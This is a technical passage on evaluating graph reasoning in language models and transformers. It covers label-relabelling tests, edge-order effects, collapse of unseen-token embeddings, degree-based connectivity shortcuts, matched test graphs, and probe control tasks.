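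Relabelling changed G1's accuracy more than Qwen's, partly because the node labels in the Erdős benchmark leak information about the graph's structure. In the bipartite matching task, the nodes form two groups, with edges only between the groups, and the model has to pair up as many connected nodes as it can. Erdős always gives the first group the labels 1 to some number x and the second group the rest. G1 could learn this pattern in training, and random relabelling removes it.

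G1's accuracy fell more than Qwen's, but its answers were generally more consistent. For tasks with numerical answers, Herbst and colleagues measured how widely each model's answers spread across the ten relabelled copies, and Qwen's generally spread more. They attribute G1's narrower spread mostly to its being better at the tasks, since correct answers to all the copies also agree. G1 also had more accuracy to lose, since the 7-billion-parameter version started from 69% on the original benchmark and the Qwen model of the same size from 34%. Neither the fall in accuracy nor the spread of answers is enough on its own to show that training on graphs made the model more or less dependent on labels.

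Edge order had a large effect even when the labels stayed the same. When Herbst and colleagues shuffled a sorted edge list, G1-7B fell from 74.0% to 49.0% on shortest paths and from 85.0% to 7.9% on bipartite matching. The labels in the shuffled lists still showed which of the two groups each node belonged to, so G1 must have been relying on the order as well. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, stayed near 98% on shortest paths but fell from 94.0% to 69.7% on matching.

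The effect isn't specific to models trained on graphs. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the labels fixed and compared listing the edges in random order with listing them in the order a breadth-first search reaches them. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 51.3% on shortest paths with the search order and 30.1% with random order. On connectivity, it scored 89.4% and 78.4%, respectively. The results for gpt-oss-120B suggest that the effect is much weaker in newer and larger models on the simpler tasks.

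Yuan and colleagues tested new node names instead of permuting the existing ones. They posed each shortest-path problem with standard names such as 0 and 1, and with random integers such as 8392. They also posed it as a plain graph problem and as a story, such as one about walking to a hospital.

| Model | Plain, standard names | Plain, random integers | Story, standard names | Story, random integers |
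|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| gpt-5-nano | 83.3% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| deepseek-3.2-reason | 96.6% | 91.5% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-plus | 80.4% | 82.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 23.3% | 13.3% | 56.7% | 68.3% |

Using random integers as node names lowered most scores on the plain problems but raised the scores of four of these five models on the stories. If the models handled random integers badly, their story scores should have dropped too. Many of the gaps may be noise. Most scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which implies about 60 questions per condition, so a gap of five points is three questions. Each graph appears under every naming scheme, so counting how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right would have been more informative than comparing the totals.

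Yuan and colleagues also trained a model, GRAIN, which writes the graph out in a standard format and passes it to a conventional solver. It scored 96.8% when trained with varied names and 79.2% without them. The solver's results don't depend on names, so the lost points must come from turning the text into a graph or choosing what to ask the solver. Any relabelling test could therefore include an easy check of whether the model can copy out the edges under the new names. If it can't, its failure on the path question is weak evidence about how it finds paths.

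### A model that gets the graph separately

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) compares G1-7B with GREG, a model that doesn't read edges as text. GREG starts from G1-7B, but its prompt lists only the nodes, and a separate graph network receives the edges. This network gives each node random numbers, mixes them along the edges, and averages the result over many draws. The resulting vector depends on the node's position in the graph, not its name. GREG adds this vector to the node's hidden state at every layer. It also restricts attention between node tokens to nodes at most three edges apart.

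The Erdős test set was relabelled in two ways. The integer scheme kept numbers as labels but reordered the nodes and shuffled the edge lists. The hex scheme replaced the numbers with hexadecimal hashes, which were not used as labels in training either G1-7B or GREG. Under the integer scheme, G1-7B's performance fell by 15 percentage points, while GREG's held steady. Under the hex scheme, both models' performance fell a lot, though GREG kept more of its performance.

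The integer scheme changed the labels and the edge order together, so the 15-point fall doesn't prove that G1-7B depends on labels. Herbst and colleagues had found that shuffling the edges alone lowers the same model's score on shortest paths by 25 points. GREG has no edge list in its prompt, so the scheme changed only its labels. Separating the two causes would take four runs of G1-7B: the original prompts, new labels only, shuffled edges only, and both changes.

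GREG's losses under the hex scheme are more revealing because its graph network never receives the labels. The information about each node's position was therefore as good as before, so the losses must have come from the language model, which still has to find the named nodes in the prompt and write their names in the answer. A hash usually takes several tokens, and two hashes can share some of them, so even checking whether two names match becomes harder. A model can therefore have accurate information about graph position and still fail when the labels are unfamiliar. The test would be fairer if the new labels had the same number of tokens as the old ones.

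### Why unseen labels can defeat a sound method

If the model still answers correctly when the nodes have labels that never appeared in training, that is strong evidence against label lookup, because it can't have learned any associations with those labels. A failure on this test is much harder to interpret.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) ask *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* They study tasks built from templates, such as deciding whether two symbols are the same (AA, BB) or different (AB, BC), and test on symbols absent from the training data. They prove that a very wide one-layer transformer can learn any such task when the answer is a number or a category. Its error is at most

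C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability close to 1 − δ, where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and ρ measures diversity. If the most common symbol fills a given template's blanks in one example out of 1,000, ρ is about 1,000. More examples alone are not enough if the same few symbols keep recurring. Ordinary fully connected networks fail at this however much data they get.

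Transformers can succeed because attention compares tokens with each other. Let X be a matrix with one row per token in the prompt, with a 1 in the column for that token and 0s elsewhere. Then XXᵀ has a 1 wherever two places in the prompt hold the same token and a 0 everywhere else. In the example tree, the 6 in 4>6 and the 6 in 6>2 give a 1, and they still would if both were renamed 900. XXᵀ therefore contains the information needed to match labels, regardless of which labels are used.

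An attention head computes its scores as XWXᵀ, where W is a matrix of learned weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced W with W + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number. This adds aXXᵀ to the scores, so the head can use the matches directly, without learning a separate entry for each label. The change cut the data needed on several tasks by about a factor of ten. Some heads in GPT-2 already have weights with an unusually strong diagonal, so ordinary training can produce something similar.

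Writing an unseen symbol is a different problem from recognising one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with large embeddings makes almost no progress early in training at copying a symbol it hasn't trained on, even when that symbol is the whole prompt. Training adjusts the output weights along the directions of the symbols it has seen, and a new symbol points in a nearly perpendicular direction. Adding a similar term, bI, to the weights that carry information out of the head fixes this, because the token's own vector then passes straight through. A graph test should therefore ask a yes-or-no question, such as "is there a path from 900 to 712?", before asking the model to write the path. If the model answers the question correctly but writes the wrong path, it may have found the right one and been unable to write its node labels.

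A later study found that this fix is not enough when several labels are new. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained ten-layer transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B?" Solving these resembles following edges in a graph. They kept 100 tokens out of training, then tested the models on puzzles that used those tokens for either the queried symbol alone or every symbol. Standard transformers failed in both cases. Models with an added copying mechanism handled one new symbol if training had used enough different symbols, but failed when every symbol was new.

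The reason is that the unseen tokens had become almost indistinguishable. These models use the same vectors to read tokens and to write them, and training pushes down the probability of every token that is never the right answer. Lazić and colleagues prove that under gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, r the maximum length of the model's final hidden state, and p the highest probability it gives either token on a training example. As the model learns not to produce these tokens, p approaches zero and the factor drops below 1, so the vectors keep moving together. In the example tree, all the labels would end up with nearly the same vector. Label matching depends on telling labels apart, so it would fail even in a model that had never used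 label lookup.

Freezing the vectors at their random starting values let the models generalise to puzzles in which every symbol was new, though some needed more varied training data than others. This supports the explanation but doesn't fully isolate it, because freezing also stops the vectors from storing anything about particular labels. The explanation also has a counterexample. When Lazić and colleagues reset the vectors regularly for only the first 10,000 steps, the vectors for unseen symbols later collapsed again, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Yet models with the copying mechanism still did well unless they had trained on few symbols, apparently because their attention was sharp enough to pick up the small remaining differences.

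The same thing happens in released models. Google's Gemma 3 has 99 tokens reserved for later use. Their average cosine similarity is 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter version, against 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 against 0.01 in the 27-billion-parameter version. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version on logic puzzles, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps with the reserved tokens. A tester who used the reserved tokens as node labels because they seem ideal as unseen labels could easily mistake this slower learning for a failure to reason.

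Replacing one label first and then all of them shows whether a model struggles with a single unfamiliar token or with telling several apart. If it handles permuted familiar labels and conflict cases well but fails once every label is new, the failure most likely comes from the new tokens rather than from label lookup.

Anyone training a model from scratch can avoid the problem. Işık and colleagues gave all interchangeable tokens one shared learned vector, then attached a random vector to each token and redrew it at every training step. The model learns what kind of thing a label is from the shared vector and can use the random vector only to tell labels apart, so a new label needs only a new random vector. After training on formulas with at most five propositions, their model solved 90.8% of a test set whose formulas had up to ten.

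## Why a model can pass the relabelling test and still use a shortcut

Relabelling can only detect rules that depend on labels. A rule such as "two nodes with many edges are probably connected" gives the same answers whatever the nodes are called, so a model can rely on it and still pass every relabelling test. The two-layer connectivity models of Ye and colleagues did this. They solved nearly every new random graph but almost no graphs made of two ten-node chains or two ten-node cliques (fully connected groups). The study also explains how training produces such a rule.

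Their transformers receive the graph as a table, not a list of edges. The table, E, has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and 1s down the diagonal. Each row is one token. The model outputs a table of the same size, in which a positive score means it predicts a path between two nodes. Exact match accuracy is the share of graphs on which the model gets every pair right.

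The training graphs have 20 nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability 0.08, so a node has about 1.5 edges on average. The models were trained on a billion such graphs, once each. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs, so the models can't have done well on the held-out graphs by memorising the training graphs.

### Finding paths by multiplying matrices

Having only two layers doesn't explain the failure on chains. Ye and colleagues showed this by working out how far a transformer can see by multiplying E by itself. The entry for nodes i and j in Eᵏ counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where each step either follows an edge or stays put. For the chain 1-2-3:

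```
      1 1 0            2 2 1
E  =  1 1 1      E² =  2 3 2
      0 1 1            1 2 2
```

The entry for nodes 1 and 3 is 0 in E because they share no edge, and 1 in E² because one two-step walk joins them. A high enough power of E has a positive entry for every connected pair and a 0 for every other pair.

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified model called the Disentangled Transformer. It has only attention, and each layer appends its output to the hidden state instead of adding it, which makes each layer's contribution easy to follow. The model starts from h₀ = [I, E], where I is the identity matrix, and layer ℓ computes

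h_ℓ = [h_(ℓ−1), (1/n) ReLU(h_(ℓ−1) W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)ᵀ) h_(ℓ−1)]

Here n is the number of nodes, W_ℓ holds the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is the sum of all the n × n blocks in the last hidden state.

Suppose every W_ℓ is the identity. The attention scores in the first layer are then I + E², and multiplying them by h₀ gives I + E² and E + E³, apart from the factor 1/n. Attention multiplies three copies of the hidden state together, so each layer triples the range, from E to E³ in the first layer and from E³ to E⁹ in the second.

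A model with L layers can therefore be perfect on every graph whose diameter, the longest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L. A ten-node chain has a diameter of 9, or 3², so two layers are enough.

Ye and colleagues also proved that such a model can't do better. If no weight is negative and the graphs are large enough (23 nodes suffice for two layers), there is a graph of diameter 3^L + 1 that the model gets wrong. If some layer links two nodes in separate components (connected pieces of the graph), we can construct this graph by keeping the few edges that cause the mistake and building a long chain from the unused nodes. If no layer does, information at most triples its range per layer, so it can't travel 3^L + 1 edges. Trained models matched this limit even though their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart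 and three-layer models on pairs up to 27, but neither was reliable beyond its limit.

The earlier paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that some transformer with d layers can decide connectivity on any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. This guarantee covers 32 nodes for 30 layers and isn't useful for two layers. An exact limit is more useful here because it separates the training graphs the model can solve from those it can't.

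### What relabelling leaves open

Now suppose that a layer treats all labels alike, and take any n × n block M of its weights. Renaming the nodes must leave the block unchanged, so PᵀMP = M for every matrix P that renames nodes. Some renaming moves any given diagonal entry to any other place on the diagonal, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some renaming also moves any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal place, so those must be equal too. That leaves two free numbers:

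M = aI + bJ

where J is the matrix of all 1s. The full weight matrix consists of many such blocks. Collecting their a's in a matrix A and their b's in a matrix B gives

W = A⊗I + B⊗J

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the matrix on the left multiplies a whole copy of the one on the right.

To see what the two parts do, take the block that compares E with itself. Multiplying E by a column of 1s gives a column d of node degrees, meaning the number of edges at each node (plus one here, because of the diagonal). The block therefore contributes

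E(aI + bJ)Eᵀ = aE² + b·ddᵀ

The score for nodes i and j is a times the number of two-step walks between them, plus b times the product of their degrees, dᵢdⱼ. Walks stay within one component, but dᵢdⱼ is large whenever both nodes have many edges, even if no path joins them. In later layers, the B⊗J part can also use the number of longer walks that start at each node, but not where those walks end.

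A node keeps its degree when its label changes, so a model with weights of this form passes the relabelling test perfectly for any A and B. When Ye and colleagues ran such a test on their trained models, both the Disentangled Transformers and the standard ones showed near-perfect agreement, layer by layer.

### The failure worked by hand

In the training data, node degrees are a good clue to whether two nodes are connected. At this density, most connected pairs lie in one large component. By a standard approximation for large random graphs, a node with one edge belongs to that component about 60% of the time, and a node with three edges about 94% of the time.

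Suppose a model calls two nodes connected if both have at least three edges. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs of nodes.

| Test graph | Edges per node | Predicted connections | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ten-node cliques | 9 | All 190 pairs | 100 pairs joined across the cliques |
| Two ten-node chains | 1 or 2 | None | 90 connected pairs missed |

Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because no rule that uses degrees alone can distinguish two inner nodes of the same chain from two inner nodes of different chains. All of these nodes have two edges, but only the pair in the same chain is connected.

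The trained models must have been using more than node degrees, because degrees alone could not make them nearly perfect on random graphs. According to the theory, they mix matrix powers with the degree rule. Exact match doesn't show how much they rely on each, since a single wrong pair out of 190 counts as a failure.

The chains are also better evidence than the cliques. Only about six nodes in a million have nine or more edges in the training data, so a model might fail on cliques because its training included hardly any graphs that dense. Nodes with one or two edges are the most common, so unfamiliar degrees can't explain the failure on chains.

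### Why training rewards the degree rule

Consider what happens if training increases B slightly. Let Dᵢⱼ be the resulting rise in the score for nodes i and j, which is never negative, and φᵢⱼ the probability the model gives to their being connected. Averaged over the training graphs, the loss changes in proportion to

Σ Dᵢⱼ (unconnected pairs) − Σ Dᵢⱼ(1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ (connected pairs)

If this is positive, training pushes B down. The factor (1 − φ)/φ is about 0.01 for a connected pair that the model rates at 99% and 99 for one that it rates at 1%, so one badly missed connection can outweigh 99 false ones.

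When a graph is within the model's capacity, the A⊗I part can find every connection by itself. Once it does, the second sum is small, and any B⊗J part only adds false connections between components. In a graph beyond capacity, some pairs of connected nodes are more than 3^L edges apart, and the A⊗I part gives them a score of zero whatever its weights are. Only the B⊗J part can raise that score, so training on these graphs increases B.

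Both parts grow at first because even easy connections still have low scores. In a one-layer model, both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, and then the mix of graphs determined which part became dominant.

The proof is cleanest for beyond-capacity graphs that are fully connected, since they have no unconnected pairs to penalise B. Such graphs are very rare in the 20-node experiment, where on average four nodes per graph have no edges. For a disconnected graph with one long component, the result depends on which sum is larger, which the theorems assume rather than prove. The claim that large graphs caused the failure therefore depends heavily on what happened when Ye and colleagues removed them.

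### Training only on graphs the model can solve

The first test of this trained one-layer Disentangled Transformers on eight-node graphs. Training brought the weights close to the form A⊗I + B⊗J, even though nothing constrained them to it. When the training set included all graphs, some of the B⊗J part remained. When it included only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the A⊗I part came to account for nearly 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size.

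The cutoff has to match the model's capacity. Models trained on diameters up to 2 solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, and models trained on diameters up to 4 did poorly on both. A cutoff of 3 worked best, so the training data should include graphs at the limit. A few graphs beyond the limit did no harm, and models still solved the test chains perfectly when the A⊗I share was above roughly 90%.

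The same filter worked on standard two-layer transformers. When trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, they succeeded on the two chains and did much better on the two cliques. The filter is easy to apply because it changes neither the model nor the loss. These results are the best evidence that the explanation holds for standard transformers, whose weights don't divide as neatly into two parts.

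The theorems assume attention-only models with no negative weights. The analysis of training also assumes layers that treat all labels exactly alike, a convenient loss function, and gradients averaged over the whole distribution of random graphs. Ye and colleagues prove that training converges with a penalty on large weights, but B disappears only if false connections outweigh missed ones when training ends. For standard transformers, the evidence for the 9-edge limit, the near-perfect relabelling scores and the benefit of filtering is experimental.

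None of these models read a list of edges. A language model given a list such as `4>1, 4>6, 1>3` has to gather each node's neighbours before it can multiply anything, so 3^L does not reliably predict what it can do.

A different input can also turn the B⊗J part into a different shortcut. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a model that applies one attention layer repeatedly. They scale the input table, P, so that every row sums to 1, which removes degrees from the row sums. After t loops the hidden state is

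U + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − U)

where every entry of U is 1/n and γ is a ratio set by training. Unless the training loops fully resolve the training graphs, γ ends up below 1. Each extra loop then spreads information further along the edges but also moves the whole table closer to U, in which all pairs look equally connected. After training with three loops on four-node chains, a model solved a pair of 16-node chains with six loops. With fewer loops it missed connections, and with more it joined the two chains. A test graph with only one component could never have revealed those false connections.

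### Building graphs that defeat a named shortcut

To detect a structural shortcut, a tester has to name it and build graphs on which it gives the wrong answer. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023) tried this with chains and cliques before Ye and colleagues did. It tested whether text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model, judged two nodes connected if the prompt mentioned them often. The chain questions asked about the two ends of a chain, which are connected even though the prompt rarely mentions them. The clique questions asked about nodes in two separate dense groups, which have no path between them but appear often in the prompt.

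| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples with reasoning steps | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| Reasoning steps, no worked examples | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% |

Counting mentions should lower the scores on both chains and cliques, but neither prompt lowered both. The right answer was yes for every chain question and no for every clique question, so a general tendency to say yes could explain the second row. Distance could explain the lower chain score in the first row, because the ends of a chain are its two most distant nodes.

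A better design uses pairs of graphs that look identical to the shortcut but have different answers. Take two separate triangles, and replace the edges 1-2 and 4-5 with 1-5 and 4-2:

```
Two triangles:  1-2, 2-3, 3-1    4-5, 5-6, 6-4
One ring:       1-5, 5-6, 6-4, 4-2, 2-3, 3-1
```

Every node has two edges in both graphs, but nodes 1 and 4 are connected only in the ring. Each node also has 3ᵏ k-step walks starting from it in both graphs, counting steps that stay put, so the B⊗J part cannot distinguish the two graphs.

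Larger rings make a better test, since a model could pass this one by detecting triangles. A two-layer model can't be expected to solve a 20-node ring, where opposite nodes are 10 edges apart. An 18-node ring and a pair of nine-node rings are within its limit, since connected nodes are at most 9 edges apart. Adding two nodes without edges to each graph brings it up to the 20 nodes the model takes as input.

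*Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations* (2020) proves that telling one ring from two is, in a formal sense, as hard as deciding connectivity for graphs in general. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses the same problem to show that, if a conjecture about parallel computing holds, transformers of limited width need more layers as the graph's diameter grows.

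The procedure for other shortcuts is similar:

1. Write the suspected shortcut as a short program and score it on ordinary test graphs. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (2026), a simple regression on the number of nodes, the number of edges and five summaries of the degrees had lower error than trained graph networks. This shows that a shortcut is available, though not that the networks use it.
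2. Build pairs of graphs that get the same answer from the shortcut but have different right answers. For degrees, pick an edge a-b in one component and an edge c-d in another, with at least one of them on a cycle, and replace them with a-d and c-b. This joins the components without changing any degree. Confirm the right answers with a conventional algorithm.
3. Keep everything else familiar, including the number of nodes and edges, and keep distances within the model's reach. Randomise the labels and any edge order, and make "yes" and "no" equally common.
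4. Add graphs on which the shortcut gives a specific wrong answer, such as chains and cliques, and check pair by pair whether the model makes the same mistakes.
5. Run the test on a model that should pass, such as one trained only on graphs within its capacity. If that model fails too, the test may be too hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

Passing the test rules out only the shortcut that the tester named. The path-star task, for example, has a shortcut that doesn't involve node degrees.

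The kind of change used to build the pairs also matters, especially if the model was trained to ignore certain changes. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained graph transformers to find minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect all of a graph's nodes. Attaching extra nodes to a graph through a single edge can't change which of the original edges belong to the tree, but attaching them through two edges can. Training models to keep their answers the same after single-edge attachments cut the share of cases with a wrongly changed answer on 16-node graphs from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

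But the models had also become worse at responding to attachments that changed the right answer. When a two-edge attachment removed an original edge from the tree, models without this training changed their prediction for that edge 97.6% of the time, compared with only 66.0% to 79.0% for models with it. Dong and Qin also changed the right answer by lowering the weight of an edge inside the original graph. Models with and without the training responded about 99.5% of the time, so a tester who used only that change would have concluded that the training did no harm.

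## Training a probe for depth without letting it read the label

Relabelling and matched pairs of graphs show how a model's answers change, but not what its hidden states contain. To study those, researchers keep the model fixed and train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property such as depth from the hidden states. If the probe predicts depth well on new graphs, the hidden states contain something correlated with depth, but that may just be the node's label. Probes for grammar have the same problem. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, a probe can learn that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model has computed about the sentence.

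### What to predict and where to look

A probe should target the property the question depends on. For a path question, this is often distance from the goal. A probe for depth or role needs one hidden state, while a probe for distance or adjacency (whether two nodes share an edge) needs two.

It also helps to work out what a probe could score by using simpler information. In the complete binary tree with 15 nodes, a probe can get the depth of 13 nodes right from the number of edges at each node alone, as the data audit showed. A high depth score on this tree therefore means little unless the probe also gets the two nodes at depth 1 right. For adjacency, only 14 of the 105 pairs of nodes share an edge, so a probe that always predicts no edge is right for the other 91.

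The next choice is which token's hidden state to use. In the prompt `4>1, 4>6, 1>3, 1>7, 6>2, 6>5 | 2 : 4`, node 6 appears three times. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the first 6 can reflect only the edges 4>1 and 4>6. If a shuffled list began with 6>2, the hidden state at the first 6 couldn't encode the node's depth, and a probe's failure there wouldn't be evidence about whether the model represents depth. One solution is to repeat the label after the prompt and use the hidden state there, since it can reflect every edge. But this makes the label very easy for the probe to read and gives the model an input it doesn't normally get.

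Training a probe on the model's written answer causes a different problem. If the answer is a shortest path, any two nodes are as far apart in the answer as they are in the tree, so a distance probe could succeed just by counting places. In *H-Probes*, language models wrote out paths through trees of three or seven nodes, with labels shuffled for each tree, and the probes used the hidden states of the node tokens in the final answer. Half of the tasks asked for one shortest path, and the rest for two in a row. In the seven-node example tree, the path from 2 to 3 is 2, 6, 4, 1, 3, so nodes 2 and 1 are three edges apart in the tree and three places apart in the answer.

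*H-Probes* reports that its distance probe generalized well to deeper trees while its depth probe generalized weakly, and suggests that models represent distance more robustly than depth. But a probe that only counted token positions in the answer would also generalize well. Training a probe on those positions alone would show how much of the result position counting explains.

### Layer, type of probe and loss

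Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and report the best one. If they pick that layer on the test set, the reported score will be too high, a problem that *H-Probes* acknowledges in its own results. It is better to pick the layer on a separate validation set and show the scores for all layers. In *H-Probes*, the correlation between predicted and true depth was only 0.37 to 0.42 for the three reasoning models, even at the best layer. The largest model solved 88.5% of the tasks but had the lowest correlation. It may still contain depth information that the probes missed, because they used only the 10 main directions of variation in the hidden states, and correlations rose when they used more.

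A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. A small neural network can find more complicated patterns, but it may also compute part of the answer itself, which the researcher then credits to the model. The choice of probe can also change which layers seem to matter. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares probes that measure straight-line distance with probes that use hyperbolic geometry, in which space expands quickly enough to fit a branching tree. On DeepSeek-R1, the performance of the straight-line probes fell sharply by the final layer, while that of the hyperbolic probes held up throughout. A fall in the last layers may therefore mean only that the information has changed form.

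The loss depends on whether the probe treats depth as a number, a set of unordered classes or a ranking. In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) tried all three on logic problems and found similar patterns across layers, though the classifier was worse at identifying the deepest node.

Rankings are usually scored by Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they match. This can be misleading in a tree because so many nodes share a depth. On the 15-node tree, a probe that only distinguishes leaves from other nodes has a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with true depth, even though it can't separate the root from a node at depth 2. So it helps to check separately how often the probe correctly orders nodes at depths 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, and so on.

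### A probe that reads only labels

Suppose a data generator numbers 80% of its 15-node trees level by level and shuffles the labels in the other 20%. A probe given only a node's label can predict the depth where that label usually appears: 0 for label 1, 1 for labels 2 and 3, 2 for labels 4 to 7, and 3 for labels 8 to 15.

This probe gets every node right in the trees numbered level by level. In a shuffled tree, it is right only when a label happens to land at its usual depth, so its expected accuracy is

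(1/15)² + (2/15)² + (4/15)² + (8/15)² = 85/225 ≈ 37.8%

On the mixture, it scores

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 37.8% ≈ 87.6%

The probe's 87.6% accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states encode depth, even though always guessing depth 3 would score only 53.3%. On fully shuffled graphs, the same probe does worse than the constant guess because it still assigns shallow depths to labels 1 to 7, even when they mark leaves.

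The tester can detect this by scoring the shuffled trees in the test set separately. An overall score of 90% could mean 100% on the numbered trees and 50% on the shuffled ones, which is again below the constant guess.

Retraining the probe on shuffled trees shows whether the hidden states contain information about the graph, whereas testing the original probe on those trees shows what that probe relied on. A retrained probe that used only the labels would learn to predict "3" every time and score 53.3%. If the retrained probe scores much higher, the hidden states contain information about the graph, even if the original probe didn't use it because labels were easier to use.

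### Holding out combinations of label and depth

Keeping each graph entirely in the training or test set, as in the data audit, doesn't stop a probe from reading labels, because the same labels appear in both sets. In the example, removing duplicates would expose the problem, since all the trees numbered level by level have the same edges. Removing duplicates wouldn't help if the trees varied in shape and the generator still numbered each one from the root down, because low labels would then mark shallow nodes in thousands of different graphs.

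A stricter split holds out some of the 60 combinations of 15 labels and four depths. A simple scheme is to hold out label *n* at depth *n* mod 4, the remainder when *n* is divided by 4. For label 6 that is depth 2, so the probe trains on label 6 at other depths and on other labels at depth 2, but never on label 6 at depth 2.

1. Generate trees with shuffled labels and divide them into training and test trees.
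2. Drop the held-out combinations from the probe's training data, but keep the other nodes in those trees. The model still reads each tree in full.
3. Score the probe on the test trees, comparing held-out and familiar combinations at each depth.
4. Repeat with *n* + 1, *n* + 2 and *n* + 3 in place of *n*, so that every combination is held out once.

A probe that uses only depth will score the same on held-out combinations of label and depth as on those it saw in training, while one that uses only labels will score 0% on the held-out combinations, because it has never seen those labels with those answers. A small gap between the two scores is hard to interpret, because the split creates a weak association between label and depth. If label 6 never appears at depth 2 in training, for example, label 6 becomes evidence for the other depths.

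Holding out whole labels avoids creating this association. The tester could train the probe on nodes labelled 1 to 10 and test it on nodes labelled 11 to 15. The model was trained on all 15 labels, so this avoids the problem that unseen tokens cause in relabelling tests. But the vector for a held-out label may shift the probe's output by an amount that the probe's training didn't correct for. Success is therefore strong evidence of structural encoding, while failure may only mean that label and depth information overlap in the hidden state.

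### What each control rules out

Controls show what a probe can score without the information it is meant to find. The table lists four useful controls. Its last column gives the best score a label-reading probe could get on the 80/20 mixture, where such a probe scores 87.6% on real depth.

| Control | What a low score rules out | Label-reading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the depths among all nodes | Errors in scoring, or test answers leaking into training | 53.3% |
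| Give each label a fixed random "depth" | Answering from the label | 100% |
| Show the model the node's text without the graph | Labels or wording that predict depth by themselves | 87.6% |
| Use an untrained model | Input tokens and architecture being enough without training | 87.6% |

Shuffling the depths is the weakest of these controls because it breaks the link between depth and labels as well as the link between depth and the graph. The label-reading probe therefore beats this control by 34 points and appears to pass. *H-Probes* uses this kind of baseline, but the weakness matters less there because the labels were already shuffled for each tree.

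Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the second control, using words, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word one part of speech, kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. For graphs, label 6 might be assigned "depth 3" in every tree, whatever its real depth. The probe can learn these assignments only by identifying the label. Its best possible score is the share of test nodes whose labels occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the others.

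These two controls are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes Hewitt and Liang's method as assigning random labels to inputs, which would also describe shuffled targets. Their method is useful because a word gets the same random answer each time it appears.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on this control. For the label-reading probe it is 87.6% − 100%, or −12.4 points. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

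| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained almost nothing on the real task but became much better at memorising words. Dropout, a common way to stop networks from overfitting, didn't consistently help. For properties that involve two words, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed rule, such as "always point to the first word". A control for a probe that predicts each node's parent could work the same way.

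The control can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Its probe could rely more on the words themselves, so its similar accuracy doesn't show that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

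Untrained models can be strong baselines for graphs too. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) probed graph networks and graph transformers trained on molecules, and found that randomly initialised models encoded some properties as well as trained ones did. Even with random weights, a model mixes information between connected atoms.

The fixed random depth matters most here because it directly tests the main rival explanation, that the probe could be answering from labels. It keeps the model, layer, hidden states and type of probe the same. If the control score is near chance and the depth score is high, the probe probably isn't relying on labels.

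A high control score shows that the label is readable, but not that the depth probe used it. If a model's hidden states encode both label and depth perfectly, a linear probe could score 100% on both tasks, with a selectivity of zero, even though the depth encoding is real. This will be common in models that answer with labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

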